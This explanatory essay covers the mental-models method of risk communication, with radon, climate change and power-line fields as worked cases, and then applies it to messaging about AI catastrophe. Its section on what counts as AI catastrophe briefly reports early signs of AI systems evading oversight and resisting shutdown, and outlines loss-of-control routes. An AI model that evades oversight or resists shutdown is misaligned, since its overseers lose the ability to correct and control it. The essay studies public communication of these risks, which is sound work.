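# The mental-models approach to risk communication, applied to AI catastrophe

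## What the mental-models approach is and what counts as AI catastrophe

The mental-models approach is a risk-communication method for designing messages about a hazard, such as a brochure, a web page or a briefing for voters. Researchers record what specialists know about the hazard, interview lay people about what they already believe, and then write a message about the differences between the two that affect people's decisions. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the approach at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff define risk communication as exchanging information so that someone can decide well about a possible harm.

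The mental-models approach differs from ordinary science teaching because it aims to help people make decisions. In a biology lesson on viruses, the teacher chooses the topics and the goal is for pupils to understand viruses. A message about the risk from a particular virus should help readers make better choices, such as whether to get a vaccine, so its topics depend on the choices they face. The writer has to find out what those choices are, and what readers already think, before writing.

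### Why experts guess badly

Most communicators skip that inquiry. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe the usual routine in the book chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*. The communicator asks technical experts what to tell the public, then passes a draft around the office or sends it to an expert committee for approval. The people who approve it may know very little about the audience. If readers miss the point, the communicator may well decide that the readers were stupid or hysterical.

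Expertise is part of the trouble because, as Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) point out in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, specialists come to find their own knowledge obvious after years of training and forget what it was like not to have it. Their example is the "100-year flood", an engineers' term for a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Lay people take the term to mean something more likely and more predictable than that. (If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and two can happen in successive years.) An engineer who knows the river well also might not guess that residents care more about how high the water will come than about how often, and that they prefer a concrete forecast, such as a foot of water in the house.

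Communication specialists are not necessarily better at guessing what people will accept. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, describes a test of one manual written by such specialists. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, had hired three leading experts on risk communication to advise plant managers. The experts read the research literature closely and wrote a manual on comparing risks, with 14 sample passages for a plant that makes ethylene oxide, some meant as good examples and some as bad. Carnegie Mellon researchers asked several samples of Americans to imagine that a friend managed the plant and was about to speak to a community group, and to rank the passages for him. The researchers found no correlation between what the manual predicted people would accept and what they actually accepted.

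Morgan concludes that nobody can yet predict how people will react to a message without testing it on real people. He does not think the three experts misread the literature. The test covered only risk comparisons for one imaginary plant, and the participants did not live near it. But the experts predicted such reactions for a living, so the result is hard to blame on a chemist's poor sense of how the public will react.

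### From numbers to mental models

The founders of the mental-models approach started with other methods. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) reviews two decades in which risk communicators tried one method after another. At first they thought it was enough to get the numbers right, and later that it was enough to tell people the numbers. When that failed, they tried explaining what the numbers meant, and Fischhoff places the mental-models approach at this stage.

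A communicator can't explain every number, so they have to choose which ones to explain. Fischhoff describes how his colleague Jon Merz did this for carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck. Merz built an explicit model of the patient's choice and calculated how much learning about each possible side effect would change the expected utility of the options (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). Only a few of the many side effects were decision-relevant, meaning that knowing about them could change which option a patient should choose. Fischhoff thinks a doctor should not hide the others, but should above all make sure that the patient understands these few.

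Merz's calculation works for people who know nothing beforehand and need only a few estimates to make a well-defined choice. Often neither condition holds. People already have beliefs about most hazards, and Fischhoff observes that many are not much interested in estimates. They want to know how the risky process works, perhaps to follow a public debate about a technology. The mental-models approach is an attempt to serve these people while staying as disciplined as Merz about what to leave out.

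The National Science Foundation supported the project, which brought together psychologists, engineers, an economist and several doctoral students, including Atman and Bostrom. All four founders set out the method for researchers in Atman, Bostrom and colleagues' *Designing Risk Communications* (1994). Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues' *Risk Communication* (2002) is a practical manual, meant to be treated as "a field guide rather than a cookbook", according to its preface. Researchers have since applied the method to dozens of subjects, including vaccines, storm surges and industrial accidents, though radon gas in homes remains the standard case.

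### The basic terms

A mental model is the set of beliefs about how something works that a person uses to interpret new information and predict what will happen. It need not be accurate. The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* quotes a definition of a mental model as a mixture of facts, mistaken assumptions, value judgements and uncertainty. Readers will interpret any brochure using the mental model they already have.

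The expert model is the corresponding account from specialists and the scientific literature: a diagram of the causes of a hazard, its effects and the actions that could change them. Researchers usually draw it as an influence diagram, a chart of decisions and uncertain factors in which arrows show which factor affects which. A very small one has three nodes:

age → severe COVID-19 ← vaccination

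Age is a factor nobody chooses, vaccination is a decision, and severe illness is the outcome people care about. The arrow from age to illness means that learning someone's age should change the forecast of whether they will become severely ill, so P(severe illness | age) differs from P(severe illness). The arrow from vaccination means the same thing, and it also shows where a person can act. Real expert models have many more nodes, but their arrows are read the same way.

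Once the diagram exists, researchers can compare lay beliefs with it. A gap is something in the expert model that bears on a person's decision and is missing from that person's mental model. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give an example from interviews about childhood vaccination, in which people described immunity as something the vaccinated individual gets and left out the protection a community gains when most of its members are vaccinated. A misconception is a lay belief that conflicts with the expert model. When utilities began to install smart meters, which record a household's electricity use over short intervals, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom found that people expected the meters to give advice on individual appliances, but the utilities' actual purpose was to charge more at peak hours. Calling such a belief an error assumes that the expert model is right, which nobody would dispute in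 the case of smart meters.

### The five steps

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* sets out the procedure in five steps.

1. Expert model: researchers review the literature, consult specialists and draw the influence diagram.
2. Interviews: an interviewer asks lay people a very open question about the hazard, lets them talk until they have nothing more to add, and only then becomes more specific.
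3. Confirmatory survey: researchers turn the beliefs from the interviews into a questionnaire and give it to a larger sample, to measure how common each belief is.
4. Drafting: the team writes a message about the gaps and misconceptions that matter most for people's decisions.
5. Testing: members of the intended audience read the draft, and the team revises it and tests it again.

The mental-models approach doesn't start with a survey, because a preset list of questions suggests ideas to people and leaves out concerns the researchers didn't think of. Morgan contrasts two studies of what Americans worried about. In one, pollsters working for the Environmental Protection Agency gave people a long list of alarming things and asked how serious each was, and hazardous waste sites came out as a leading fear. In the other, researchers gave people seven minutes to write down as many risks as they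 could. In the pilot, people listed their love lives, losing their jobs, their children failing at school and eternal damnation. The researchers had to narrow the question to health, safety and the environment to get the kind of answers they wanted, and even then people named ordinary pollutants more often than exotic ones (21% against 13%).

Other accounts divide these five steps differently. Morgan's own 1997 account has four, because it starts with the interviews and includes the analysis of what people need to know in the drafting. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also have four, but they keep the expert model as a separate step and combine the interviews with the survey. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff have five, but they separate gathering the science from drawing the diagram and make the comparison of models its own step. The work is much the same in each version, except that Kara Morgan and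 Fischhoff leave out the survey, which a team needs to tell a common belief from one person's odd idea.

### What counts as AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe here means harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control over society. Most of the harms that people now associate with AI, such as bad medical advice, fraud and lost jobs, are much smaller. The definition includes disasters that kill many millions of people but not everyone. Experts often estimate "P(doom)", the probability of an existential catastrophe, but that figure may exclude such disasters.

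Writers on AI catastrophe usually describe four routes to it. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do mass harm, such as by making a biological or chemical weapon. In loss of control, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. In a gradual loss of human influence, governments, companies and individuals hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer steer their society, even though no single step looks dangerous. In conflict, AI makes a war between major powers more likely or more destructive.

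These routes overlap, and other lists categorize the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, has three categories, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026): malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks (which include risks to human autonomy). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses four causes of existential catastrophe, including loss of control and one involving competition. The researchers asked 241 language models, the kind of AI that produces text, to pick the most likely cause, and almost all picked loss of control. According to the paper, these answers probably reflect the models' training data and their developers' choices. They are better evidence of which catastrophe people write about most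 than of which is most likely.

As of December 2026, leading AI systems work as agents. A person sets a goal and the system carries out the steps, which on a software project can amount to a day or more of a skilled person's work. A system that manages a hard task may still fail at a simpler one. The 2026 safety report found possible early signs of behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight and resisting shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

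### Whose expert model?

The procedure requires an expert model to compare lay beliefs with, and that model must be more accurate than the public's. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* states this as an assumption of the method, and it is a reasonable one for radon.

Experts have disagreed about other hazards, sometimes sharply, and not always about the facts. Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, notes that two specialists can accept the same probabilities and the same harms and still rank risks differently, because one looks at the worst outcome and the other at the average loss. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 500,000. The second causes an average of 50 deaths a year, so it is the smaller risk by average loss but by far the larger by worst outcome. Specialists who rank these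 hazards differently could still draw the same influence diagram.

Experts disagree about what the diagram for AI catastrophe should show. Some call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports individual estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero to 99%. In *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) advise that the expert panel must include people with opposing views when the subject is contested. This is sound advice for choosing the panel, but it doesn't settle what diagram the panel should draw.

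The method allows an expert model to be corrected. Researchers in Kenya who studied why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses learned that consumers feared the chemicals in it, which the experts had not known. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend adding such factors to the diagram. But adding a missing factor is much easier than resolving a disagreement between two groups of specialists about the arrows. For example, a lay person might believe that engineers could always switch off a dangerous AI system. If the expert model has an arrow from growing capability to resistance to shutdown, that belief is a misconception, and the message should address it. An expert who thinks such resistance implausible would leave the arrow out and might consider the same belief sound.

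## How the procedure worked on radon, climate change and electric fields

Radon specialists have no such disagreement about the arrows. Radon is a radioactive gas that forms underground as uranium in rock and soil decays. It has no colour or smell, and it seeps into houses, where breathing it for years can cause lung cancer. Bostrom recounts that in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the American public ranked indoor air pollution far lower.

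Householders can test for radon with a cheap kit, and if the level is high, a contractor can usually fix the house by installing a pipe and a fan that draw the gas from under the floor and release it above the roof.

### Building the radon diagram

A radon specialist knows far more than any householder needs. In *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, a chapter of their 2002 manual, the founders of the mental-models approach advise researchers to let the audience's decisions settle what goes into the diagram. They add that no single expert has to know everything in it. A householder makes two decisions about radon: whether to test the air and, if the level is high, whether to pay for a repair. A simplified diagram for these decisions starts with the physical chain:

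radon in soil gas → radon entering the house → radon in indoor air → radiation dose to the lungs → lung cancer

Soil gas is the air between grains of soil, and the amount of radon in it depends on the local geology. The gas enters a house wherever the building touches the ground. CRCPD (2018), an association of American radiation officials, lists entry points such as cracks in concrete floors and walls, floor drains, gaps around pipes, and sump pits, which are holes that collect groundwater under a basement. Air pressure is often slightly lower indoors than in the soil, so the gas flows inward. Well water also releases some radon, for example in the shower, but this source is small in most homes, so a diagram for these two decisions can leave it out. Nobody can predict the level in a particular house from these routes, so the owner has to test.

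The level indoors depends on how fast radon comes in and how fast it goes away. Once the two balance,

C = E / (V × (a + λ))

where C is the concentration of radon, E is the amount that enters each hour, V is the volume of the house, a is the number of times an hour that fresh air replaces the air indoors, and λ is the rate at which radon decays. Radon has a half-life of 3.8 days, so λ is about 0.0076 per hour. If a is 0.5, fresh air removes radon about 66 times as fast as decay does. A repair works mainly on E. If it cuts E by 90%, C also falls by 90%, and this takes less than a day because the old gas soon leaves the house.

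Radon decays into radioactive solid particles, many of which cling to dust in the air. People breathe them in, and their radiation damages lung cells. The dose therefore depends on both the radon level in the house and how much time a person spends there. To support the arrow from dose to lung cancer, EPA (2025) describes risk models from studies of underground miners, who breathed a great deal of radon, and from residential studies, which compare the homes of people with and without lung cancer. Smoking has its own arrow into lung cancer, since radon is much more dangerous to smokers.

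The householder's decisions form a second chain, which joins the first:

test → known radon level → repair → radon entering the house

In an influence diagram, an arrow into a decision shows what the person will know when they decide. Here, the householder sees the test reading before choosing whether to repair the house. No arrow runs directly from the test to lung cancer, because a test can prevent cancer only if the householder might make repairs after a high reading.

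### The belief that radon is permanent

Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan published their interviews about radon in 1992. The interviewer opened with "Tell me about radon". Engineering students did the first interviews, but a public health nurse took over after people began getting the students to explain radon to them. Some of what people believe about radon would not have occurred to a researcher. According to Morgan, about a third of Americans believed that radon permanently contaminates a house and that nothing can be done about it.

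They were reasoning sensibly from what they knew. Morgan explains that people had heard of very long-lived radioactive materials and lingering pesticides, but nobody had told them that radon's decay products are short-lived. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology, compare the belief to what people think about Superfund sites, the toxic waste sites that the federal government cleans up. These householders' understanding lacked the diagram's arrow from repair to radon entering the house.

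Without that arrow, testing makes little sense. Suppose a test costs $20, a house has a 10% chance of a high level, and repairing a house with a high level is worth $3,000 more to the owner than it costs. The test is then worth 0.1 × $3,000 − $20 = $280. Now suppose the owner believes that no repair exists. To that owner, a high reading would bring no benefit and would create a moral dilemma if they ever wanted to sell the house. If they would pay $1,000 to avoid that dilemma, the test is worth −$20 − 0.1 × $1,000 = −$120. The figures are invented, but they show how one false belief can make a worthwhile test seem like a bad purchase.

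EPA did not know about this belief when it wrote its first citizen's guide to radon and mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies. The guide told householders to measure their radon, and Morgan suggests that some of them may have rationally decided against it. A more frightening guide would not have changed their minds, because people who believe nothing can be done about radon see no benefit in testing for it, however deadly it is. Bostrom warns that describing how severe a risk is without explaining how to control it may only cause undue worry.

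To correct the belief, a writer has to explain that radon soon leaves a house once the supply stops, and that a contractor can stop most of the supply. This explanation should appear next to the advice to test, because it gives readers the reason to test. The Carnegie Mellon researchers briefed EPA at length before the agency issued its second guide. Morgan calls that guide much improved, but his praise is weak evidence because his own group had helped. Atman and colleagues also used the method to design two radon brochures. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three brochures by testing them on readers.

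Other beliefs could keep people from testing. Bostrom reports that some people thought radon came mainly from industrial or mining waste, such as the residue from milling uranium ore. Someone who believes this and lives far from any mine will see no reason to test, although soil gas is the main source for most people. Many others first needed to learn that radon exists. In a 1993 survey that Bostrom cites, 39% of people in Georgia had never heard of it. The figure was 31% among white people and 60% among others, and 57% in households with incomes under $25,000 compared with 33% in richer ones.

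Householders who know all this still may not pay for a repair. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) surveyed New Jersey residents who had tested their homes and found more than 4 picocuries per litre, the level at which EPA recommends a repair. They were well informed, but people with very high readings differed little from those just over that level in their emotions or their plans to act, and excessive optimism was more common than overreaction. The paper concludes that householders need active guidance as well as information. These residents had already tested, so the study provides little evidence about people who thought testing pointless. It does suggest that there are obstacles to repair that a better brochure might not remove.

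### Climate change and the ozone hole

In the early 1990s the same research group interviewed people about climate change. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that people mentioned the ozone hole, aerosol spray cans and carbon dioxide as causes, but rarely energy use.

People had confused ozone depletion with global warming. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used widely in spray cans, destroy that ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light that reaches the ground causes skin cancer. Global warming happens mainly because carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat. Morgan notes that people expected global warming to cause more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone depletion. Some also took the greenhouse effect literally and imagined a hot, steamy climate. People who blamed spray cans for warming were partly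 right, since CFCs also trap heat, but CFCs were never the main cause.

These people generally thought global warming was bad and very likely, and many thought it had already begun, but they lacked a good idea of what to do about it. They proposed controls on pollution in general, especially from cars and factories, and few linked these controls to carbon dioxide and energy use. They also seemed unaware that the United States had already banned CFCs for nonessential uses such as spray cans. Bostrom gives the belief about spray cans as an example of a misconception that can lead people to support measures that don't work.

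For *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the interviews to write a questionnaire, which 177 people filled in. Most did not understand that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any significant warming, or that fossil fuels are the largest source of the added carbon dioxide. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18% mentioned burning fossil fuels without prompting, though most people can identify several of the right causes when given a list. The 177 respondents were not a random sample, but they had more education than most Americans, so the general public probably knew less.

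*Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of giving the same questionnaire to a similarly educated group in 2009. People now rarely blamed ozone loss for warming and were far more likely to name energy use. They had also begun to distinguish actions against climate change from good environmental habits in general. But many named natural cycles as a key cause, and people still did not seem to fully appreciate how much carbon dioxide and fossil fuels matter. The results show that a confusion as widespread as the one about ozone can fade within a generation. They are not evidence that the mental-models researchers' own messages worked, because climate change had received enormous attention from politicians and the media in the meantime.

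Resilience's *Americans' knowledge of climate change* reports a 2010 national survey in which only 57% of Americans knew that the greenhouse effect refers to gases that trap heat, and only 50% understood that human activities cause most of the warming. People who know that energy use matters still have to choose what to change. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom criticize experts for giving long lists of actions, which make it hard for people who want to help to see that efficient light bulbs do more than turning off the lights.

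Surveys about climate change are harder to interpret than surveys about radon, because people's answers may express their attitude to the environment. People who agree that burning fossil fuels contributes to warming are also very likely to agree with false statements that express concern about the environment, such as that sulphur emissions contribute to warming. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values affect beliefs about facts, cites Reynolds and colleagues, among others, for this finding. Someone who answers correctly about fossil fuels may therefore be worried about pollution in general without knowing what carbon dioxide does.

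### Electric and magnetic fields

Power lines and electrical appliances produce electric and magnetic fields. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers studied what people knew about these fields, one early interviewee said that radiation leaks out of nuclear power plants, travels along the power lines and leaks onto people. Morgan recalls that the team thought it had a serious problem, but later studies showed that few people shared the interviewee's belief.

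Morgan and Daniel Read, who had led the climate survey, made a much more useful finding. Lay people tend to know that the fields weaken with distance from the source, but they underestimate how quickly. The magnetic field of a typical power line falls roughly with the square of the distance, because the currents in its wires largely cancel each other out. At ten times the distance, the field is about 1/100 as strong. The field of a small appliance falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so moving an electric clock from 20 centimetres to 2 metres from a sleeper's head cuts its field there to about 1/1,000.

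Someone who doesn't know that fields weaken with distance may worry about a power line several streets away and ignore the clock by the bed. For a person who wants to reduce their exposure, this fact is more useful than almost anything else in the physics of fields, and they can act on it at no cost.

Morgan says it was fairly hard to write survey questions about electric fields that were in everyday language, yet precise enough that every physicist or electrical engineer would give the same correct answer. Some answers were also hard to classify. For example, people sometimes said they could feel the fields when they walked under a power line. Very strong fields do cause physical sensations, but Bostrom points out that people are extremely unlikely to encounter such fields in daily life. She concludes that the belief is probably a misconception, but warns that misconceptions can be difficult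 to tell apart from disagreements.

### The conditions for success

Radon was the easiest of these subjects for the mental-models approach. The researchers could identify the people who had to decide, the two decisions they faced and a false belief that made the first, whether to test for radon, seem pointless. Correcting that belief gives householders a reason to buy a test.

The decisions on climate change are less clear. A person can insulate a house, drive less or vote for a tax on carbon, and each choice calls for different facts. Cutting one household's emissions also makes almost no difference to the climate it lives in, whereas a repair removes most of its radon. The confusion about ozone led people towards actions that would do little about warming, such as avoiding spray cans. The mistake about distance could similarly lead people to take precautions against the wrong source.

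All three cases relied on scientific agreement, but the experts did not have to agree about everything. In the early 1990s scientists still argued about how much the world would warm. Read and colleagues allowed for this by asking whether people knew what the main cause would be *if* significant warming occurred. The dispute about electric and magnetic fields was deeper, because scientists did not know whether the fields harmed anyone. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when the evidence is limited. But no one disputed how fast the fields weaken with distance, so researchers could call the lay belief about distance an error without knowing whether the fields cause cancer.

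## Choosing between informing decisions and raising concern

The EPA wanted people to test their houses for radon, and most people who understood radon had good reason to test, so one brochure could both inform and persuade. With AI catastrophe, the two aims can conflict. Suppose a woman believes that nearly all AI experts expect human extinction. She reads a leaflet explaining that experts disagree widely and that some put the chance near zero. She understands the leaflet and worries less than before.

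That leaflet succeeds if the sender wants to inform her decisions, but not if the sender wants to raise concern. So before a team does any research, it should decide whether it would call a message successful if a reader understood everything in it and worried less. Some senders will reply that nobody who really understood AI would worry less. That prediction may be right, but the team still needs to know what it will do if it is wrong. Suppose draft A raises the share of correct answers in a test of understanding from 40% to 70% and leaves concern unchanged, while draft B raises the share only to 50% but increases concern sharply. A team would print A if it wants to inform readers and B if it wants to raise concern.

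Many messages aim both to inform and to persuade. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a continuum from purely persuasive messages, which aim to change behaviour, to purely informative ones, which aim only to be understood. Interviews with lay people can help in designing either kind. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit, uses such interviews to design messages meant to shift public thinking.

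### Fischhoff's case for informing

Non-persuasive communication is judged by whether people understand their choices, whatever they then choose. Fischhoff has argued for it since long before anyone campaigned about AI. In *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), an interview, he recalls that in the 1970s companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology asked him and his fellow psychologists for help. The companies said they had a wonderful technology, but the public didn't understand it and so thought it too risky. Campaigners on AI catastrophe want people to worry more, not less, but like those companies, they have decided how worried people should be before asking the public anything.

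Fischhoff would start from the audience's decisions instead. His 2013 account of science communication begins, like the mental-models approach, with the choices people face. In an article for the news site SciDev.Net, Fischhoff describes how scientists can find out what those choices are. They let people talk until they can paraphrase them well enough to hear "Yes, you understand us" in reply. He adds that telling people what they already know wastes their time and their trust. (Which decisions ordinary citizens face about AI catastrophe is a harder matter than it was for radon.)

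In 2007 Fischhoff argued that non-persuasive communication suits even the most urgent matters, using climate change as his example. But he also cared about raising concern. In a 2016 blog post, *Climate Talk*, he called climate change a major gamble with our future and discussed how to get it the attention it deserves. He also asked climate activists to test their messages and stop trusting their hunches about what people need to hear.

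Trust is one reason to inform people even when the danger is urgent. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff argue in *Issues in Science and Technology* that informing protects scientists from being accused of spinning the facts to achieve policy goals. That protection is arguably more valuable when the problem is urgent, because people will need to believe the same scientists again when the evidence changes.

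Informing people will not make them agree. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged-In*, quote Fischhoff's 1995 view that the best outcome is "fewer, but better conflicts". Two voters might understand what a law on AI licences would do and still vote differently, because one cares more about safety and the other about cheaper medicine. Fischhoff also warned that risk communication should not cover up when people are getting a bad deal. If AI companies impose a risk on people who never accepted it, explaining the risk clearly doesn't make the arrangement fair.

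### The advocates' case for public pressure

Advocates start from politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that AI will not get adequate rules unless at least some groups of voters demand them. Politicians respond to issues that voters rank highly, and lobbyists and officials settle the rest. Polls find broad support for regulating AI, but people rank it below war, climate change and unemployment. With a powerful technology lobby and a Trump administration friendly to it, Trippenbach and colleagues expect American policy to favour speed over safety by default. They point to campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that put an issue on the agenda, and to research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy result since 1945. (Precedents like these flatter campaigning, since campaigns that achieved nothing are easier to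 forget.)

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for two think tanks and a campaign agency, argue against warning everyone about extinction. They say that, as of late 2025, three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. About 60% of people told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI, but the figure was not rising.

They propose three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and, when they get one, tend to cling to their existing worldview. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but a person who adds the first six months' increase ten times expects it to grow elevenfold, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody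 has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. The explanation about death also fits badly with their own best example. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after press coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. People sought out that story even though it was about death. The explanation also fits badly with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that the paper counts among the films that mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This may explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but not why so many people watched a film about their own deaths. Of the three explanations,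 the lack of personal experience fits these cases best.

### The test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the strongest and weakest at motivating action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A respondent therefore saw each message about three times.

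Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well, and the three of them were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

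These scores are relative, so they would look much the same whether respondents were ready to act on all 18 messages or on none. The test also didn't record whether anyone acted. Respondents judged what would move them, which people often get wrong. The paper's focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

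Each theme was also represented by only three messages. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Respondents picked the other two mental health messages as strongest about as often as they picked them as weakest. The paper reports that theme mattered more than style, but better messages about extinction might still have scored higher.

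Messages about weapons that people build with AI's help did better than messages about extinction, and mass death from such a weapon would also be an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons messages' score. Even so, the test gives little support to the idea that people don't respond to catastrophe at all, and more to the idea that they respond to one they can picture.

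The proposed strategy is to campaign on jobs and children, and to use the public pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might later help against a dangerous system. The paper compares this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one political issue called the environment. It also says that the campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots, or provoke a backlash against a "moral panic". The message test measured only respondents' choices, so it doesn't show whether the strategy would work.

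### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Other critics think extinction warnings are too effective at raising concern. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and urged people to talk about the risks AI poses today. If the editors were right, raising concern about extinction would come at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

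Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential threats, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ across groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

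The table shows how the ratings changed among people who read about existential threats. The adjusted P value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value under 0.05 counts as evidence that a change was not just chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
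| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one row suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the threshold. Study 3, with 4,800 people compared with 3,000 in Study 2, did not reproduce this result. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than their title makes. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

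The headlines changed what people believed about extinction, at least for a few minutes, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that people cannot take in such messages. This is consistent with the message test, since a headline can change people's beliefs without getting them to sign a petition.

Participants also rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. Taken literally, this means human extinction would matter about as much as misinformation. Perhaps the scale was too short, since someone who gives job losses an eight can rate extinction only two points higher. Or perhaps participants were imagining something milder than extinction. Researchers could use open interviews to distinguish these explanations, which they can't do from ratings alone.

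People can worry more about present harms and extinction at the same time, but regulators have fixed budgets and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found that attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction grew, and had in some cases risen. That is reassuring, though attention to present harms might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

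### Informing people while fearing the worst

Can someone who thinks AI may kill everyone inform people without trying to persuade them? Grist's *scientists and social power* dismisses the attempt by climate scientists, arguing that because they want society to act, they should either accept that they are persuading and take responsibility for it, or stay out of public debate. Fischhoff himself has warned, in an article quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, that scientists can let their values influence what they write without noticing.

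Complete neutrality is impossible, if only because somebody chose the subject. Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, draws on a theory of communication that says anyone who asks for your attention implies that what they have to say is relevant to you. Sending people a leaflet about AI extinction therefore implies that extinction is worth thinking about, even if the leaflet is balanced.

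A sender with opinions can still inform people. Brown's standard is an accurate and balanced account of the evidence as the sender sees it, with facts chosen for their relevance to the reader's values, and it allows recommendations. A surgeon who hopes a patient will choose an operation can explain its risks properly. Similarly, a researcher who fears AI can give her estimate of the danger, say that it is her own, and report that other specialists put it near zero. Since she may not notice where her fear has shaped the text, she should ask one of those specialists to read the draft.

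### What persuasion costs in trust

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive texts adapted from British official sources with balanced versions that gave benefits, harms, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. In the experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, 1,959 people trusted the two texts about equally. In the experiment on a new nuclear power station, 1,034 people rated the balanced text slightly more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale). In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who already doubted the vaccines or nuclear power.

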